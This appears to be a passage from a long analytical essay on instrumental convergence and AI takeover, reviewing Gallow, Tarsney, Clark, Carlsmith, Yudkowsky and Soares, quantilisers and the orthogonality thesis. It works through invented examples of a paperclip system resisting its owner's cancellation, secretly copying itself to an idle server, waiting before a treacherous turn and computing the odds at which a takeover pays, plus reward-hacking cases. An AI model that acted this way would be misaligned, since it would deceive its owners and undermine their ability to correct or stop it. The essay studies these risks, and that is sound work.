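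His model yields two other biases. One is that Sia tends to prefer options that leave less to chance. She may love or hate a guaranteed outcome, but an option with many possible outcomes averages out to a middling score, so it is seldom her favourite. If the scores follow a bell curve, the expected score of an option spread evenly over 100 outcomes varies only a tenth as much as the score of a guaranteed outcome. Gallow sees no reason to think that gathering resources or technology leaves less to chance. Sia may well leave more to chance by making herself cleverer, since she can't foresee what she would choose afterwards.

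The other bias is towards keeping her present desires. Suppose Sia will choose between a and b, but can first exchange her desires for new ones that would pick a. Keeping her old desires lets her choose whichever option she now prefers, while changing them means she gets a. More than half of all random desires favour keeping the old ones. This confirms one item on Bostrom's list, although Ward, Semler and a co-author dispute even that item in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*. They argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals, because abandoning a goal breaks no rule about pursuing the goals it has. They may be right about what rationality demands, but their argument is less reassuring about an expected-utility maximiser, which by definition judges the change by the scores it has beforehand.

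Gallow stresses that one option can be more likely than another and still be unlikely. People asked to name a number up to a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but hardly anyone will say either. He can prove only that any one option has a probability of at least 25 per cent in a choice among three, or 12.5 per cent among four. This minimum halves with each further option, and among 21 options it is below one in a million. The true probability could be much higher, but nothing in the model suggests that takeover in particular has a high one. He concludes that the thesis of instrumental convergence contains some truth but is mostly false, and that we should study what desires AI systems are likely to have.

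Gallow's case is strong against anyone who argues from total ignorance of an agent's goals, but weaker against someone who starts with the paperclip order. Gallow's random desires score each complete history of the world separately, so two worlds that differ only in the colour of one curtain may have very different scores. The paperclip system gives the same score to every world with a million clips. Money and spare machines are useful to it because they make those worlds more probable. People routinely give machines goals with this structure, though a random draw would almost never produce one.

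Clark replies to Gallow with an argument that uses no random draws or averages. If a goal takes time to achieve, a shutdown before the end makes success less likely. Clark extends the point to every human power to cancel a goal. If there is a 5 per cent chance that the factory owner will cancel the order, and a cancelled order is worth nothing to the system, his power to cancel lowers the value the system can expect by up to a twentieth. The system would therefore gain from making him less likely to cancel. Even a system that cared about people would gain, since it could make itself indispensable or persuade the owner not to cancel without harming anyone.

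The argument covers only agents that treat their goal as settled and see no benefit in correction. Clark accepts that it reverses for an agent that is unsure what it should be doing, like the machines Russell recommends. Clark also concedes to Gallow that the argument shows the direction of an incentive but not its strength, so it doesn't predict what an agent will do. The incentive may even be harmless, since the easiest way for the paperclip system to avoid a cancellation is probably to deliver good clips on time.

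### Which kinds of power attract everyone?

Tarsney thinks the convergence premise is partly right and tries to isolate the part that is. In his model, an agent moves through a tree of choices and chance events until it reaches one of a fixed set of outcomes. At each position in the tree, the agent has access to certain lotteries, each of which assigns a probability to every outcome. He defines having more power as having a wider range of lotteries to choose from.

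Tarsney then asks what a "random agent" would choose. This agent maximises expected utility, and its scores for outcomes come from a process that favours no outcome over another, rules out no pattern of scores, and never produces an agent that is indifferent to everything. Unlike Gallow, he doesn't assume that the scores of different outcomes are independent. He proves a separate result for each of several possible meanings of a "wider range".

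| Position A gives more power than position B because … | Offered A or B, a random agent … |
|---|---|
| A offers every lottery that B offers, and at least one more | is more likely to choose A, but not certain to |
| from any lottery that B offers, A also allows a small shift of probability between any two outcomes | is certain to choose A |
| A offers every lottery that B offers, and more, once we relabel the outcomes | is at least as likely to choose A as B |
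| A allows the small shifts in every direction, once we relabel the outcomes | is more likely to choose A, but not certain to |

Money comes close to the kind of power in the second row, to the extent that it improves an agent's chances whatever its goal. Survival roughly fits the first row, because a surviving agent can do nothing and get nearly the same lottery over outcomes as if it had been destroyed, and it can choose other lotteries as well. Free information fits too, because an agent can always ignore it.

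The third row is the weakest because an extra lottery may appeal only to agents that would have chosen the position offering it anyway. In Tarsney's example, going up gives outcome 1 with probability 1/2, outcome 2 with 1/3 and outcome 3 with 1/6. Going down offers the same lottery with the probabilities of outcomes 1 and 2 swapped, plus another in which outcome 2 has probability 2/3 and the others 1/6 each. An agent goes up if it prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2, and down if it prefers outcome 2. Each would make the same choice without the extra lottery, so going down is no more popular even though it offers more options.

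Gallow objects that definitions like these make the premise true but trivial. If power means a useful ability that has no downside, then it is good to have, but the same is true of free birthday candles. Tarsney replies that his results also show something about what agents would give up for power. When one position beats another in the sense of the second row, every agent that isn't indifferent to everything will accept some small risk of a worse outcome to reach it.

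He agrees that real options are rarely ordered so neatly, because nearly every action closes some possibilities while opening others. If the paperclip system seizes a warehouse, it gains the wire inside but loses the supplier's goodwill. None of the four definitions ranks its position after the seizure against its position before.

A better definition of power won't fix this, because Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power could predict what random agents will choose. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes and two positions. In the "strike-out" position, the agent removes one outcome, leaving the other nine with a probability of 1/9 each. In the "boost" position, it raises one outcome's probability to 1/4, leaving the other nine at 1/12 each.

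An easy-to-please agent scores nine of the ten outcomes as 1 and the other as 0. Striking out the bad outcome guarantees it a score of 1. Boosting a good outcome leaves the bad one with a probability of 1/12 and gives an expected score of 11/12, so the agent prefers to strike out. A hard-to-please agent scores one outcome as 1 and the other nine as 0. Striking out a worthless outcome gives its favourite a probability of 1/9, while boosting the favourite gives it 1/4, so this agent prefers to boost.

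Which position gives more power depends on the agent, because an agent that is easy to please wants protection against the worst outcomes, while one that is hard to please wants a better chance of the best.

The same contrast affects the original count of ten end states. If the ten cards are all different, exactly one end state is best. If nine cards carry the same high number and one carries a low number, shutdown ties for best in nine deals out of ten. The theorem of Turner and colleagues still holds, because shutdown is never better than the best room, but it is worse in only one deal out of ten.

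### Near-absolute power

Tarsney's ranking problem disappears for absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, because no expected-utility maximiser can do better than that. Real agents will never quite have it, but being able to bring about nearly any outcome with near-certainty is nearly as attractive. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence will be most predictive for agents that have a good chance of reaching this position. If future AI systems exist alongside many others of similar strength, as powerful people do now, seeking power will be risky and will often require them to give up other things they want. The premise may then be of little use in predicting what they will do. The success premise covers whether any AI system could get near absolute power.

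Even absolute power need not reduce anyone else's power. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, each willing to accept whatever toppings another suggests. Each of them has absolute power over the pizza. Power becomes at least partly a contest when agents want different things and won't give way. Tarsney leaves for later work the question of when an agent would gain by disempowering the others.

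He also leaves open how often a random agent would seek power if it might fail and failure would leave it much worse off. The two agents with ten outcomes give some idea of the range. Suppose both are in the boost position and can gamble on absolute power. Success gives each its favourite outcome, and failure gives each an outcome that it scores as 0. The hard-to-please agent should gamble if its chance of success is above 25 per cent. The easy-to-please agent already expects 11/12, so it should gamble only if its chance is above about 92 per cent. From the strike-out position, the hard-to-please agent should gamble if its chance is above about 11 per cent, and the easy-to-please agent should never gamble because it has nothing left to gain. A system that wants as many paperclips as possible is very hard to please in this sense, while one with an order for a million is much easier to please.

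## Does a goal that can be completed limit what the agent wants?

The paperclip system is told to make only a million clips, and sceptics see this limit as a remedy. Once it has made them, it should have no use for more wire or land.

Bostrom considers this remedy in *Superintelligence* (2014) and doubts that it works. He argues that a reasonable agent never assigns exactly zero probability to having failed. The counting machine may have a fault, or a crate may be short. Counting again therefore has a slightly higher expected score than stopping, and so does counting a third time. Bostrom calls the result infrastructure profusion, in which an agent turns everything within reach into equipment for a goal that seemed to need very little. This can happen even when the order is tiny. *Superintelligence 12* (2014), a reading group's summary of his chapter, describes the case with ten paperclips,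 and Carlsmith recalls a version with one in *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* (2025).

Bostrom's reply is correct for an expected-utility maximiser whose only goal is to have a million clips, but such a system doesn't value certainty for its own sake. A recount helps only because the system could make up any shortfall it found, so what it can gain is strictly limited. If it is 99.9999 per cent sure after three counts, anything it does next, from a fourth count to conquering the solar system, can raise its chance of success by at most one in a million. Any plan with more than a one-in-a-million chance of losing the existing clips leaves it worse off. Seizing a power station to run more counting machines would surely be riskier than that if the station's defenders might also bomb the factory.

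A completed goal can sometimes be undone, depending on its exact wording. Nobody can undo a past delivery if the goal is to have delivered a million clips. But a system that wants a million clips to exist has to protect them from rust and thieves for as long as it cares about them. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligent AI would very probably kill everyone, give the example of an AI system that only wants a particular car to be red. It could spend extra energy making sure the car is red, then build defences so that nobody could ever paint it blue.

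### One insatiable preference

The red car example comes from *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their main argument there is about systems with many goals. Some human desires can be satisfied. A diver whose air supply fails will fight to reach the surface, but people on the surface don't hoard oxygen. The wish to make the world better is never fully satisfied, so a person who has both desires will always want more. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI systems to have many strange preferences, and a single one that is never fully met would give a system some use for all the remaining resources. They think a system is more likely to have such a preference the messier its goals are.

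The argument from insatiable preferences works when a system can gain resources without sacrificing anything else it wants. It is a much weaker guide to what the system would sacrifice to get them. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves say that most people have an insatiable preference, yet most people don't try to seize the world, partly because their other preferences count against it. Messy goals also support the sceptical case, because a system with a hundred preferences is more likely to have an insatiable preference and also more likely to have one that killing or stealing would frustrate.

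Yudkowsky and Soares would answer with their example of chimpanzees. Hardly anyone wishes chimpanzees harm, and many people work to protect them, but they are endangered because people also want land and timber. A superintelligent system would give up little by leaving humanity alone, they say, but it would give up something, so it would need a reason to do it. I think the example shows that a strong desire for what somebody has can outweigh a weak concern for them.

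They also point out that some goals have a limit too high to be reassuring. A system that needed the resources of only a few solar systems would start on Earth, and might make the planet uninhabitable before it had enough. This objection doesn't apply to a goal of making a million paperclips, which would take only a few hundred kilograms of steel wire.

### What odds would make a takeover worth trying?

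When honest work had a 98 per cent chance of completing the order, the paperclip system needed odds above 98 per cent to try seizing power instead. The same comparison works for any goal. Let D be the score the agent expects by default, if it never attempts a takeover. Let S be its score after a successful takeover and F its score after a failed one. If the attempt succeeds with probability p, its average score is pS + (1 − p)F. The attempt beats the default when

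p > (D − F) / (S − F)

Suppose the paperclip system is 99 per cent likely to complete its order without attempting a takeover (D = 0.99), and 99.9999 per cent likely to complete it after taking over the world (S = 0.999999). If a failed attempt means the system is shut down and the order is never completed (F = 0), it should attempt a takeover only if its chance of success is above about 99 per cent.

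Suppose another system scores 1 for every paperclip, without limit. It expects a million clips by default and 10^15 (a million billion) after a takeover. It should attempt a takeover if its chance of success is better than one in a billion.

The table adds some variations. All the numbers are invented.

| What the system wants, and its situation | Default | After success | After failure | Chance of success it needs |
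|---|---|---|---|---|
| A million clips, order going well | 0.99 | 0.999999 | 0 | about 99% |
| A million clips, owner about to cancel | 0.05 | 0.999999 | 0 | about 5% |
| A million clips, failure does little damage to the order | 0.99 | 0.999999 | 0.98 | about 50% |
| As many clips as possible, each worth the same | 10^6 | 10^15 | 0 | 1 in a billion |
| As many clips as possible, each tenfold increase worth the same | 6 | 15 | 0 | 40% |

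The second and third rows show how a bounded goal can stop protecting us. The system in the first row behaves well because it expects a good outcome without trying to take over, and a failed attempt would forfeit that outcome. It would have little to lose if its owner were about to cancel the order, or if a failed attempt would barely affect the order, perhaps because another factory would finish the work.

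The last row is a problem for the claim that one insatiable preference is enough, because how steeply the score rises can matter as much as whether it ever stops rising. This system always prefers more clips, but it values the step from a million to ten million no more than the step from one to ten. Its score has no ceiling, yet it still requires odds of 40 per cent. The notes to *Superintelligence 12* mention a similar suggestion by Anna Salamon, that risk-averse preferences don't lend themselves to ambitious investments.

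The one-in-a-billion figure compares attempting a takeover now with never attempting one, but a patient system could also wait. If waiting would give it a 10 per cent chance of a successful takeover later, then waiting is worth about 10^14 clips, and an attempt today makes sense only if its chance of success is at least 10 per cent. A system with an unlimited goal might therefore stay quiet for years, as Bostrom's pi-calculating agent does before its treacherous turn.

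Once the order is complete and nobody can undo it, a failed takeover would not lower the system's score, because the customer already has the clips. D and F are then equal, so by the formula any chance of success is enough to justify an attempt. But the system also has almost nothing to gain. If it was already 99.99 per cent sure it had delivered, a takeover could improve its score by at most 0.0001.

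Because a bounded system gains so little from a takeover, even a small penalty for harming people can deter it. Suppose the system, like the coffee robot, loses 0.01 for disabling a person. After delivery, it would leave people alone even if a takeover that involved disabling one were certain to succeed. It would also do so during the first row's order, where a takeover gains just under 0.01. The same penalty would not deter the system that counts every clip, because a one-in-a-thousand chance of success is worth 10^12 clips to it. The penalty would have to be about that large. Designers of a bounded system can therefore get its moral weights badly wrong and still deter a takeover, provided they include some.

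The system may still have reason to make smaller acquisitions. Suppose the paperclip system could secretly copy itself to an idle server, raising its chance of completing the order from 99 to 99.5 per cent. Its owner would scrap the order if he found out, but the chance of that is one in a thousand. Making the copy raises the system's average score from 0.99 to about 0.994, so it makes the copy. It would do so at any risk of discovery up to about 0.5 per cent. A second copy that halved the remaining chance of failure would justify only about half as much risk, and a third copy half of that. A bounded system therefore runs out of reasons to take risks fairly soon, but it still has reason to take things that nobody would notice or mind losing.

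A goal that can be completed protects us from a takeover in most of these cases. The protection is weakest where a takeover would be nearly certain to succeed and have almost no downside for the system. The numbers give a rough measure of the gap Thorstad sees between the convergence premise and the extent premise. Every system in the table has a use for power, but only one would attempt a takeover that was very unlikely to succeed.

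### Deadlines and impatience

A deadline deals with the endless recounting more neatly than a limit on the number of clips does. Gallow gives the example of an agent whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, where gathering resources first would only delay the milk. That is right about the trip to the shop, but after handing over the milk, the agent might still doubt that it had done so, and it could still correct a failure. If the goal is to deliver the milk within ten minutes, nothing the agent does after the ten minutes are up can affect its score.

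One of Carlsmith's conditions for dangerous power-seeking is that the agent cares about results far enough ahead to have time to gain power and then use it. An agent with ten minutes to finish a coding task might benefit from more computing power, but it may not have time to hack into the machines that would supply it. The time needed depends on how quickly the system can act. A one-day deadline would rule out building factories, but a fast system could break into many computers in that time.

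Discounting has a similar effect without a fixed deadline, but it removes the reason for a takeover only if the discount is steep over the time a takeover needs. Suppose a system makes a million clips a day and could make 10^15 a day after taking over, but each day's clips count for half as much as the previous day's. If a takeover takes ten days, during which the system makes no clips, the delay divides the value of the later clips by about a thousand. The system should still try if its odds are better than about one in a million. If a takeover takes 30 days, the delay divides their value by slightly more than a billion, and even a guaranteed takeover isn't worth the wait. If the value halved every year instead of every day, a takeover would have to take 30 years before the system did better by not trying.

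Carlsmith sees no strong commercial reason to build systems that plan indefinitely far ahead. He says people don't typically want an AI system to make them as much money as possible over all time. Some jobs do require planning years ahead, such as helping a company grow or managing a pension. He also warns that a system could come to care about the distant future without its designers intending it. A deadline in the owner's instructions would not limit the system unless its own goals included that deadline.

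### Agents that settle for good enough

Another approach is to change how the agent chooses. A satisficer accepts any plan whose expected score is high enough. The idea comes from the economist Herbert Simon, who held that people usually settle for an option that is good enough rather than look for the best one. If the paperclip system only needs to be 95 per cent sure that it has met its target, it can stop counting once it reaches that level. Satisficing is probably one of the special motivation systems for which Bostrom made an exception.

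The bar excludes plans that are unlikely to work, but it does not exclude drastic plans that would work. Buying wire passes at 99 per cent, and taking over the world and then buying wire also passes. A satisficer has no reason to prefer or avoid the drastic plan. It takes whichever acceptable plan it finds first. A system that learned to plan from human examples will probably think of buying wire long before it thinks of conquest, which is reassuring for easy orders. It is less reassuring when every ordinary plan falls below the bar, because the system then has to keep searching.

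An agent that wants to limit its own effort could get someone else to do the work. In *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, another page from their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a very lazy person who could create a servant to do all their work for ever. Even someone who doesn't especially mind work might find building the servant about as easy as doing the job. A lazy AI system could likewise build another system that works tirelessly. If it can run commands on a computer, starting another agent may take a single command, and it might not bother to check how the new agent was doing the job.

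Yudkowsky and Soares accept that developers could train a system to talk and act lazily, and could penalise it for working harder than a problem needed. They predict that this would be a superficial fix that would stop working as the system became capable enough to cure cancer. Their main reason is that a mind that pushes the world in some direction has a simpler structure than one that pushes only a little and never builds anything that pushes harder. They add that companies make money from tenacious agents and wouldn't pay for lazy ones anyway.

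Their commercial point is easy to believe, though a customer who orders paperclips also wants a low electricity bill. Their claim about simplicity is a prediction, which they support with a general lesson from past research but no experiment. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 12*, a reader cites Simon and says designers should drop the paperclip maximiser, since people pursue many small goals and no sensible mind would merge them into one score. Another replies that human minds are messy products of evolution, and that somebody writing a mind from scratch could give it one score to maximise. Developers now train their systems instead of writing them from scratch, which weakens that reply but also means that they can't simply write the satisficing in.

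Another contributor to that discussion proposes ordering ten paperclips "without killing people" or otherwise disturbing the world. The contributor argues that a system too stupid to understand those conditions would be too stupid to understand an order for paperclips. This is a good argument that a system able to follow the order would understand the conditions, but a system can understand a condition without caring about it.

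### Quantilisers

A quantiliser is meant to fix the satisficer's main fault, its indifference between mild and drastic plans. Jessica Taylor proposed it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which announced her work in *New paper: "Quantilizers"* (2015). Her abstract describes a maximiser told to make money on the stock market, which ignores whether it causes a crash because its score doesn't include crashes.

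A quantiliser starts with a list of plans and a probability for each, such as the chance that a competent human manager would choose it. It ranks the plans by expected score, keeps the best 1 per cent and picks one of those at random. Suppose a manager given the paperclip order would be equally likely to choose any of 10,000 plans, one of which is disastrous. A maximiser picks the disastrous plan if it has the highest score. A quantiliser picks at random from the best 100 plans, so its chance of picking the disastrous one is at most 1 in 100.

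The general bound follows from the same arithmetic. A plan that makes the cut becomes at most 100 times as likely as it was for the manager, and a plan that doesn't make the cut becomes impossible. Expected harm can therefore rise at most a hundredfold. For a quantiliser that keeps the best fraction q of plans,

expected harm ≤ (1/q) × expected harm from the manager's own choices

The bound is attractive mainly because it holds even for harms that the designers never thought to measure. If a manager would cause a catastrophe once in a billion orders, the quantiliser would cause one at most once in ten million.

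This safety makes the system less capable. A quantiliser set to 1 per cent does about as well as a manager who draws up a hundred plans and uses one of the better ones. That should be enough for making paperclips, but it won't cure cancer if no human plan would. Keeping only the best millionth of plans gets better results but raises the limit on harm to a millionfold.

The bound can also become very weak over a series of decisions. Suppose a catastrophe takes three successive steps, each of which a manager would take one time in a thousand. The manager would complete the series once in a billion tries. If the system quantilises each step separately, each step can become 100 times as likely. The whole series can then become a million times as likely, which raises its probability to one in a thousand. Any takeover would presumably involve many steps, most of them unremarkable, such as renting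 a server or hiring a contractor. The system could keep the original bound by choosing among whole plans, but then somebody would need to supply a trustworthy list of them.

A quantiliser's safety depends on the list of plans it chooses from. If the plans come from AI engineers, building a tireless agent to do the work is an ordinary plan, and the problem of the lazy person's servant returns. Nobody can score every possible plan in a real factory, either. Quantilisers are most useful as a proof that an agent can try fairly hard without trying as hard as possible, and that we can say in advance how much danger the extra effort adds.

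### When power is easy to take

The threshold formula leaves out how much the agent dislikes the steps its plan requires, which Carlsmith's framework calls inhibition. The penalty of 0.01 was a small inhibition. Carlsmith compares an agent's best plan for gaining power, against its makers' wishes, with its best alternative. He describes three other features of the agent's motivation, each of which corresponds to a term in the formula. Satisfaction (D) is how good the alternative is, ambition (S) is how much the agent values the power it would gain, and failure aversion (F) is how much it wants to avoid trying and failing.

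Carlsmith illustrates the four factors with an employee who could hack her company's payment system and steal about $10 million, with an even chance of getting away with it. She may like her job, not want $10 million if it means living under a false name abroad, think stealing is wrong, or be afraid of prison, and any of these could be enough to stop her. Carlsmith says that arguments about AI, including his own earlier work, too often considered only the usefulness of power.

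He then distinguishes easy power-seeking, where an attempt is highly likely to succeed, from non-easy power-seeking, where an attempt has a real chance of success but could well fail, like robbing the local drug store. When power is easy to take, the agent's aversion to failure hardly matters because failure is so unlikely. Its inhibitions may matter less too, if it has so many routes to power that one of them avoids everything it objects to. For example, an agent forbidden to lie might find a way to mislead people that it doesn't count as lying. The agent then only has to compare how much it wants the results of taking over with how satisfied it would be otherwise, and a very slight preference for having taken over is enough. This is why the argument about a single paperclip sounds plausible in Bostrom's setting, where one superintelligent system can defeat the rest of civilisation, but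 strange in a factory with a locked server room, where an attempt could well fail.

Carlsmith thinks inhibitions could still help even then. If designers could give a system firm aversions to lying, manipulation, hacking and taking over, he suspects few routes to takeover would remain. He finds it disturbingly plausible that, if AI improved very quickly, the first superintelligent system would be in the position Bostrom describes, but he thinks this is far from obvious, since other strong systems would exist by then. The likelihood of a takeover succeeding falls under the success premise.

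Matthew Barnett, in a comment on Carlsmith's earlier essay *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024), objects that a takeover "can be both possible and easy without being rational". He says he doesn't fully share almost anyone else's values, and the rest of the world could easily overpower him by force but hasn't. Barnett is right that ease isn't enough. With the penalty of 0.01, the paperclip system in the table's first row would decline even a guaranteed takeover. But his own safety depends only partly on other people's calculations, because most of them also think attacking him would be wrong.

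Carlsmith concludes that developers can work on an agent's options as well as its motives. They can make a takeover less likely to succeed, make honest work more rewarding for the system, or strengthen its inhibitions, and none of these has to be perfect if the others help. The table's second row provides an easy example. If the owner lets the paperclip system finish its order, or lets it count an agreed cancellation as a success, this raises the value of its default outcome and removes most of its reason to gamble.

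### An agent that misjudges its odds

All of these calculations use the agent's own estimate of its odds. A system that is 99.5 per cent sure of success will attempt the takeover in the table's first row even if its real chance is 2 per cent. In his 2024 essay, Carlsmith assumed that an agent's estimate of its chances would be at least decently accurate, though he allowed that one could relax this assumption.

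In *Misguided power-seeking*, Brad Taylor (2026) argues that AI models could successfully carry out dangerous actions as part of a plan for power that has no plausible chance of working. Models can be excellent at tasks with a clear test of success, such as hacking, but poor at judging whether a particular hack helps with a larger plan. He also thinks training can leave a model with a tendency to seek power that serves no further goal, either because reinforcement learning rewarded such behaviour or because the model has taken on a character that behaves that way. Misguided attempts would then become dangerous earlier than well-judged ones, and he recommends paying more attention to limiting what systems are able to do.

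If Brad Taylor is right about the second tendency, seeking power for its own sake, then giving the system a goal it can complete won't help much, because it would keep seeking power after making the paperclips. He illustrates the possibility with three scenarios, but these don't show how common such tendencies are. Carlsmith notes another problem with arguments that rely on irrational agents. The usual reason to expect many different systems to seek power is that doing so is rational for them. Without that reason, it is much less clear why they would all make the same mistake.

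Only some systems would have to overrate their chances of taking over. Systems that underrate their chances do nothing, so they don't offset the ones that overrate them and act. If one run in 10,000 were overconfident enough to try and had the opportunity, a company that gave its agents a million tasks would see about a hundred attempts. Nearly all would fail as takeovers, but some of the break-ins along the way might succeed.

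## Can a mind general enough to take over keep a narrow goal?

The calculations so far have taken the paperclip system's goal as given. But a system that could outwit banks, engineers and governments would have to understand people very well, and a sceptic may doubt that such a clever system would still care only about paperclips.

The usual answer to this doubt is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. The name comes from picturing intelligence and goals as the two axes of a graph, where every point is a possible agent. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, which makes the thesis fairly easy to believe. Software that finds the fastest route to a hospital can also find the fastest route to a casino. He allows a few exceptions. A very simple system might not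 have enough memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

The thesis draws some support from David Hume, who thought that beliefs can't move anyone to act without a desire. If he was right, a system could learn everything about ethics without acquiring any wish to behave well. Bostrom thinks the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong. An agent might have a standing desire strong enough to override any motivation its beliefs produced. It might become extremely intelligent without forming the beliefs that can motivate action on their own. Or it might pursue a goal even though its design was so alien that it had nothing we would recognise as a belief or a desire.

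Bostrom also borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures except those that fall on a Tuesday. He would choose an agonising operation next Tuesday over a pinprick on Wednesday. Parfit thinks this preference is irrational. Bostrom can accept this, because the man could still be brilliant at planning. Similarly, even if there are moral facts that motivate everyone who fully grasps them, a superb planner might lack the faculty needed to grasp them.

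### From possible to likely

The orthogonality thesis is only about which minds are possible. Many surgeons could commit murder skilfully, but that is no reason to expect them to do it. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people exaggerate the chance of hostile AI when they replace the modest claim about possibility with a claim about likelihood. Bales and colleagues report a related point from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, that safety depends on the goals future systems actually develop, and that human intentions, technical limits and training material will all constrain those goals. The thesis could therefore be true of minds in general but irrelevant to the ones people build.

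Bostrom wrote in 2012 that it would be easier to create an AI system that counts grains of sand or makes paperclips than one with human-like values. That was reasonable if programmers were going to write goals by hand, since nobody can write down human values in code. Language models have made the claim much less convincing. They learn from human writing first, so a developer who wanted one to care only about paperclips would have to train away much of what it had picked up from that writing. Heavy training on a single measure of success might do some of this by accident, but that would need its own evidence.

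The thesis is still useful in the argument for takeover as a reply to sceptics who think intelligence alone would make a system good, but it can't show that the system would be bad.

### Two meanings of intelligence

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept the orthogonality thesis on Bostrom's definition of intelligence but object to its use in the argument for existential risk. They reduce that argument to two premises: superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They say "intelligence" in the first premise means general intelligence, like ours but much better at nearly everything, while in the second it means only instrumental intelligence, or skill at reaching a goal one has been given. If the word changes meaning between the premises, the conclusion doesn't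 follow.

They then consider using one meaning of "intelligence" in both premises. If that meaning is general intelligence, the second premise looks doubtful, because people reflect on their goals and sometimes give them up on moral grounds. Someone brought up to count grains of sand could come to see it as a poor way to spend a life, and a mind far better than ours should be able to do the same.

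If both premises are about instrumental intelligence, the first looks doubtful. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than any human, threatens nobody because it has no information about anything outside the game. To become dangerous, it would have to reason about other things, such as power supplies and its opponents' weaknesses. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out his orders, with a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is and may lose a battle on purpose to win the war. An AI would need something like the general's kind of intelligence to take over the world.

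Müller and Cannon illustrate the difficulty with an imaginary successor to AlphaGo called AlphaGo+++. People who think a system with a narrow goal could take over expect it to work out that it can't win while it is off, that it could rob a bank to bribe its opponent, and that killing everyone would improve its chances. Yet they apparently expect it never to work out that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon think it is arbitrary to suppose that the system could reach the first three conclusions but not the last.

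Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that AlphaGo+++ could think about all of this. A superintelligent system could reflect on its goal, but it would need a standard for judging whether another goal was better. A paperclip maximiser considering whether to preserve ecosystems instead would judge by which goal led to more paperclips, so it would nearly always keep the one it had. Omohundro's chess robot would resist being rewritten to prefer checkers for the same reason.

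Häggström gives an exception in which a stronger AI system threatens to smash the maximiser and destroy every paperclip it finds, but offers to maintain a mountain-sized heap of paperclips if the maximiser adopts ecosystem preservation as its goal. The maximiser accepts and rewrites its goal because this results in the most paperclips.

He treats moral thoughts the same way. If "killing everyone is bad" means that killing everyone reduces the number of Go games won, AlphaGo+++ may correctly judge the statement false. If it means that killing causes suffering or breaks the Ten Commandments, the system can agree that it is true and respond, "Yes, but so what", because knowing that an action breaks a moral rule doesn't make an agent care about the rule.

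Häggström admits that his reply would fail if three contested philosophical claims were all true: that objective moral truths exist, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and that whoever knows them is moved to act on them. He also admits that his reply is somewhat circular, since it assumes that an agent can have a stable final goal, which could not be true if these claims were. He doubts that all three are true but won't rule it out. Even if they are, we might not be safe. Bostrom has discussed the possibility that morality requires turning all matter, including us, into whatever feels the most pleasure. Müller and Cannon themselves think there are some arguments that human extinction would be the ethically best outcome, though they don't advocate it.

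I think Häggström is right about the logic. AlphaGo is harmless because it is limited to one domain, and we could remove that limit by giving it more knowledge and more kinds of action without giving it any reason to abandon Go. The comparison with the general actually supports him, because she can redefine the problem every hour to win the war without ever having to ask whether the war is just. Müller and Cannon are right that a system broad enough to take over could think about ethics, but their argument also requires that this thinking change the system's final goal. Their evidence is that ethical thinking sometimes changes people's final goals. Bales and colleagues reply that history offers vivid examples of people who threatened large parts of humanity without any such self-examination.

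But Häggström's reply covers only agents with one final goal. The person who gives up counting sand probably also wants variety, company and other people's respect, and counting sand looks like a waste when judged by those desires. A paperclip maximiser has no other desire by which to judge making paperclips. If real systems turn out to have many desires, as people do, reflection could change what they pursue, though not necessarily for the better. Häggström credits Stuart Armstrong with pointing out that reflective minds might settle on one of an intermediate number of goals, depending on where they start. Designers would then need to start a system close enough to a good goal for it to settle there.

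### Would it misunderstand the order?

A simpler objection, which doesn't depend on a theory of ethics, is that language models are good at working out what people mean. Russell's imagined machine, which gives everyone tumours because that is the fastest way to cure cancer, seems to have badly misunderstood its instructions.

The machine is an extreme case of reward misspecification, in which designers reward something slightly different from what they want. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, describe an agent that was supposed to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one. Its designers rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside, so it learned to turn the brick upside down. Thorstad mentions another agent that earned reward when it saw few dry tomatoes, so it learned to put a bucket over its head.

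Training can also fail when the reward is correct. In goal misgeneralisation, a system learns a goal that matches the intended one in training but differs from it elsewhere. The agent that collected keys and ignored chests is one example. Another agent learned to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always in the top right corner. When researchers moved the cheese, the agent still went to the corner.

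Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think language agents largely avoid both problems. In a language agent, the program around the language model stores the agent's beliefs, goals and plans as ordinary sentences. In one experiment, a group of these agents lived in a simulated town called Smallville. The program recorded what each agent observed, then used the model to pick out the important memories and plan the agent's next day. An agent called Sam Moore, whose goal was to run in a local election, spent the day asking his neighbours for their votes.

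You can get such an agent to stack bricks by writing "Put the red Legos on top of the blue Legos", without inventing a formula about height. You can also tell it that keys matter only for opening chests and that it mustn't harm anyone. Since its plans are in plain English, people or weaker AI systems can read them and stop the dangerous ones.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini estimate how much this helps by revising Carlsmith's probabilities. His figures imply about a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI, given that human-level AI arrives. If language agents reduce two of his probabilities to a tenth of their original values and halve another, the total falls to 0.05 per cent. If they halve the first two and cut the other by a quarter, the total falls to 1.9 per cent. These totals differ by a factor of nearly 40, so the estimate depends heavily on the size of each reduction, which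 Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini don't measure.

Thorstad makes a similar argument about training errors. Most known examples involve very simple systems, and he expects broader training to narrow the range of mistakes, much as wider experience does in people. When he suggested to GPT-4o that it collect keys and ignore the chests, the model explained why this would be counterproductive.

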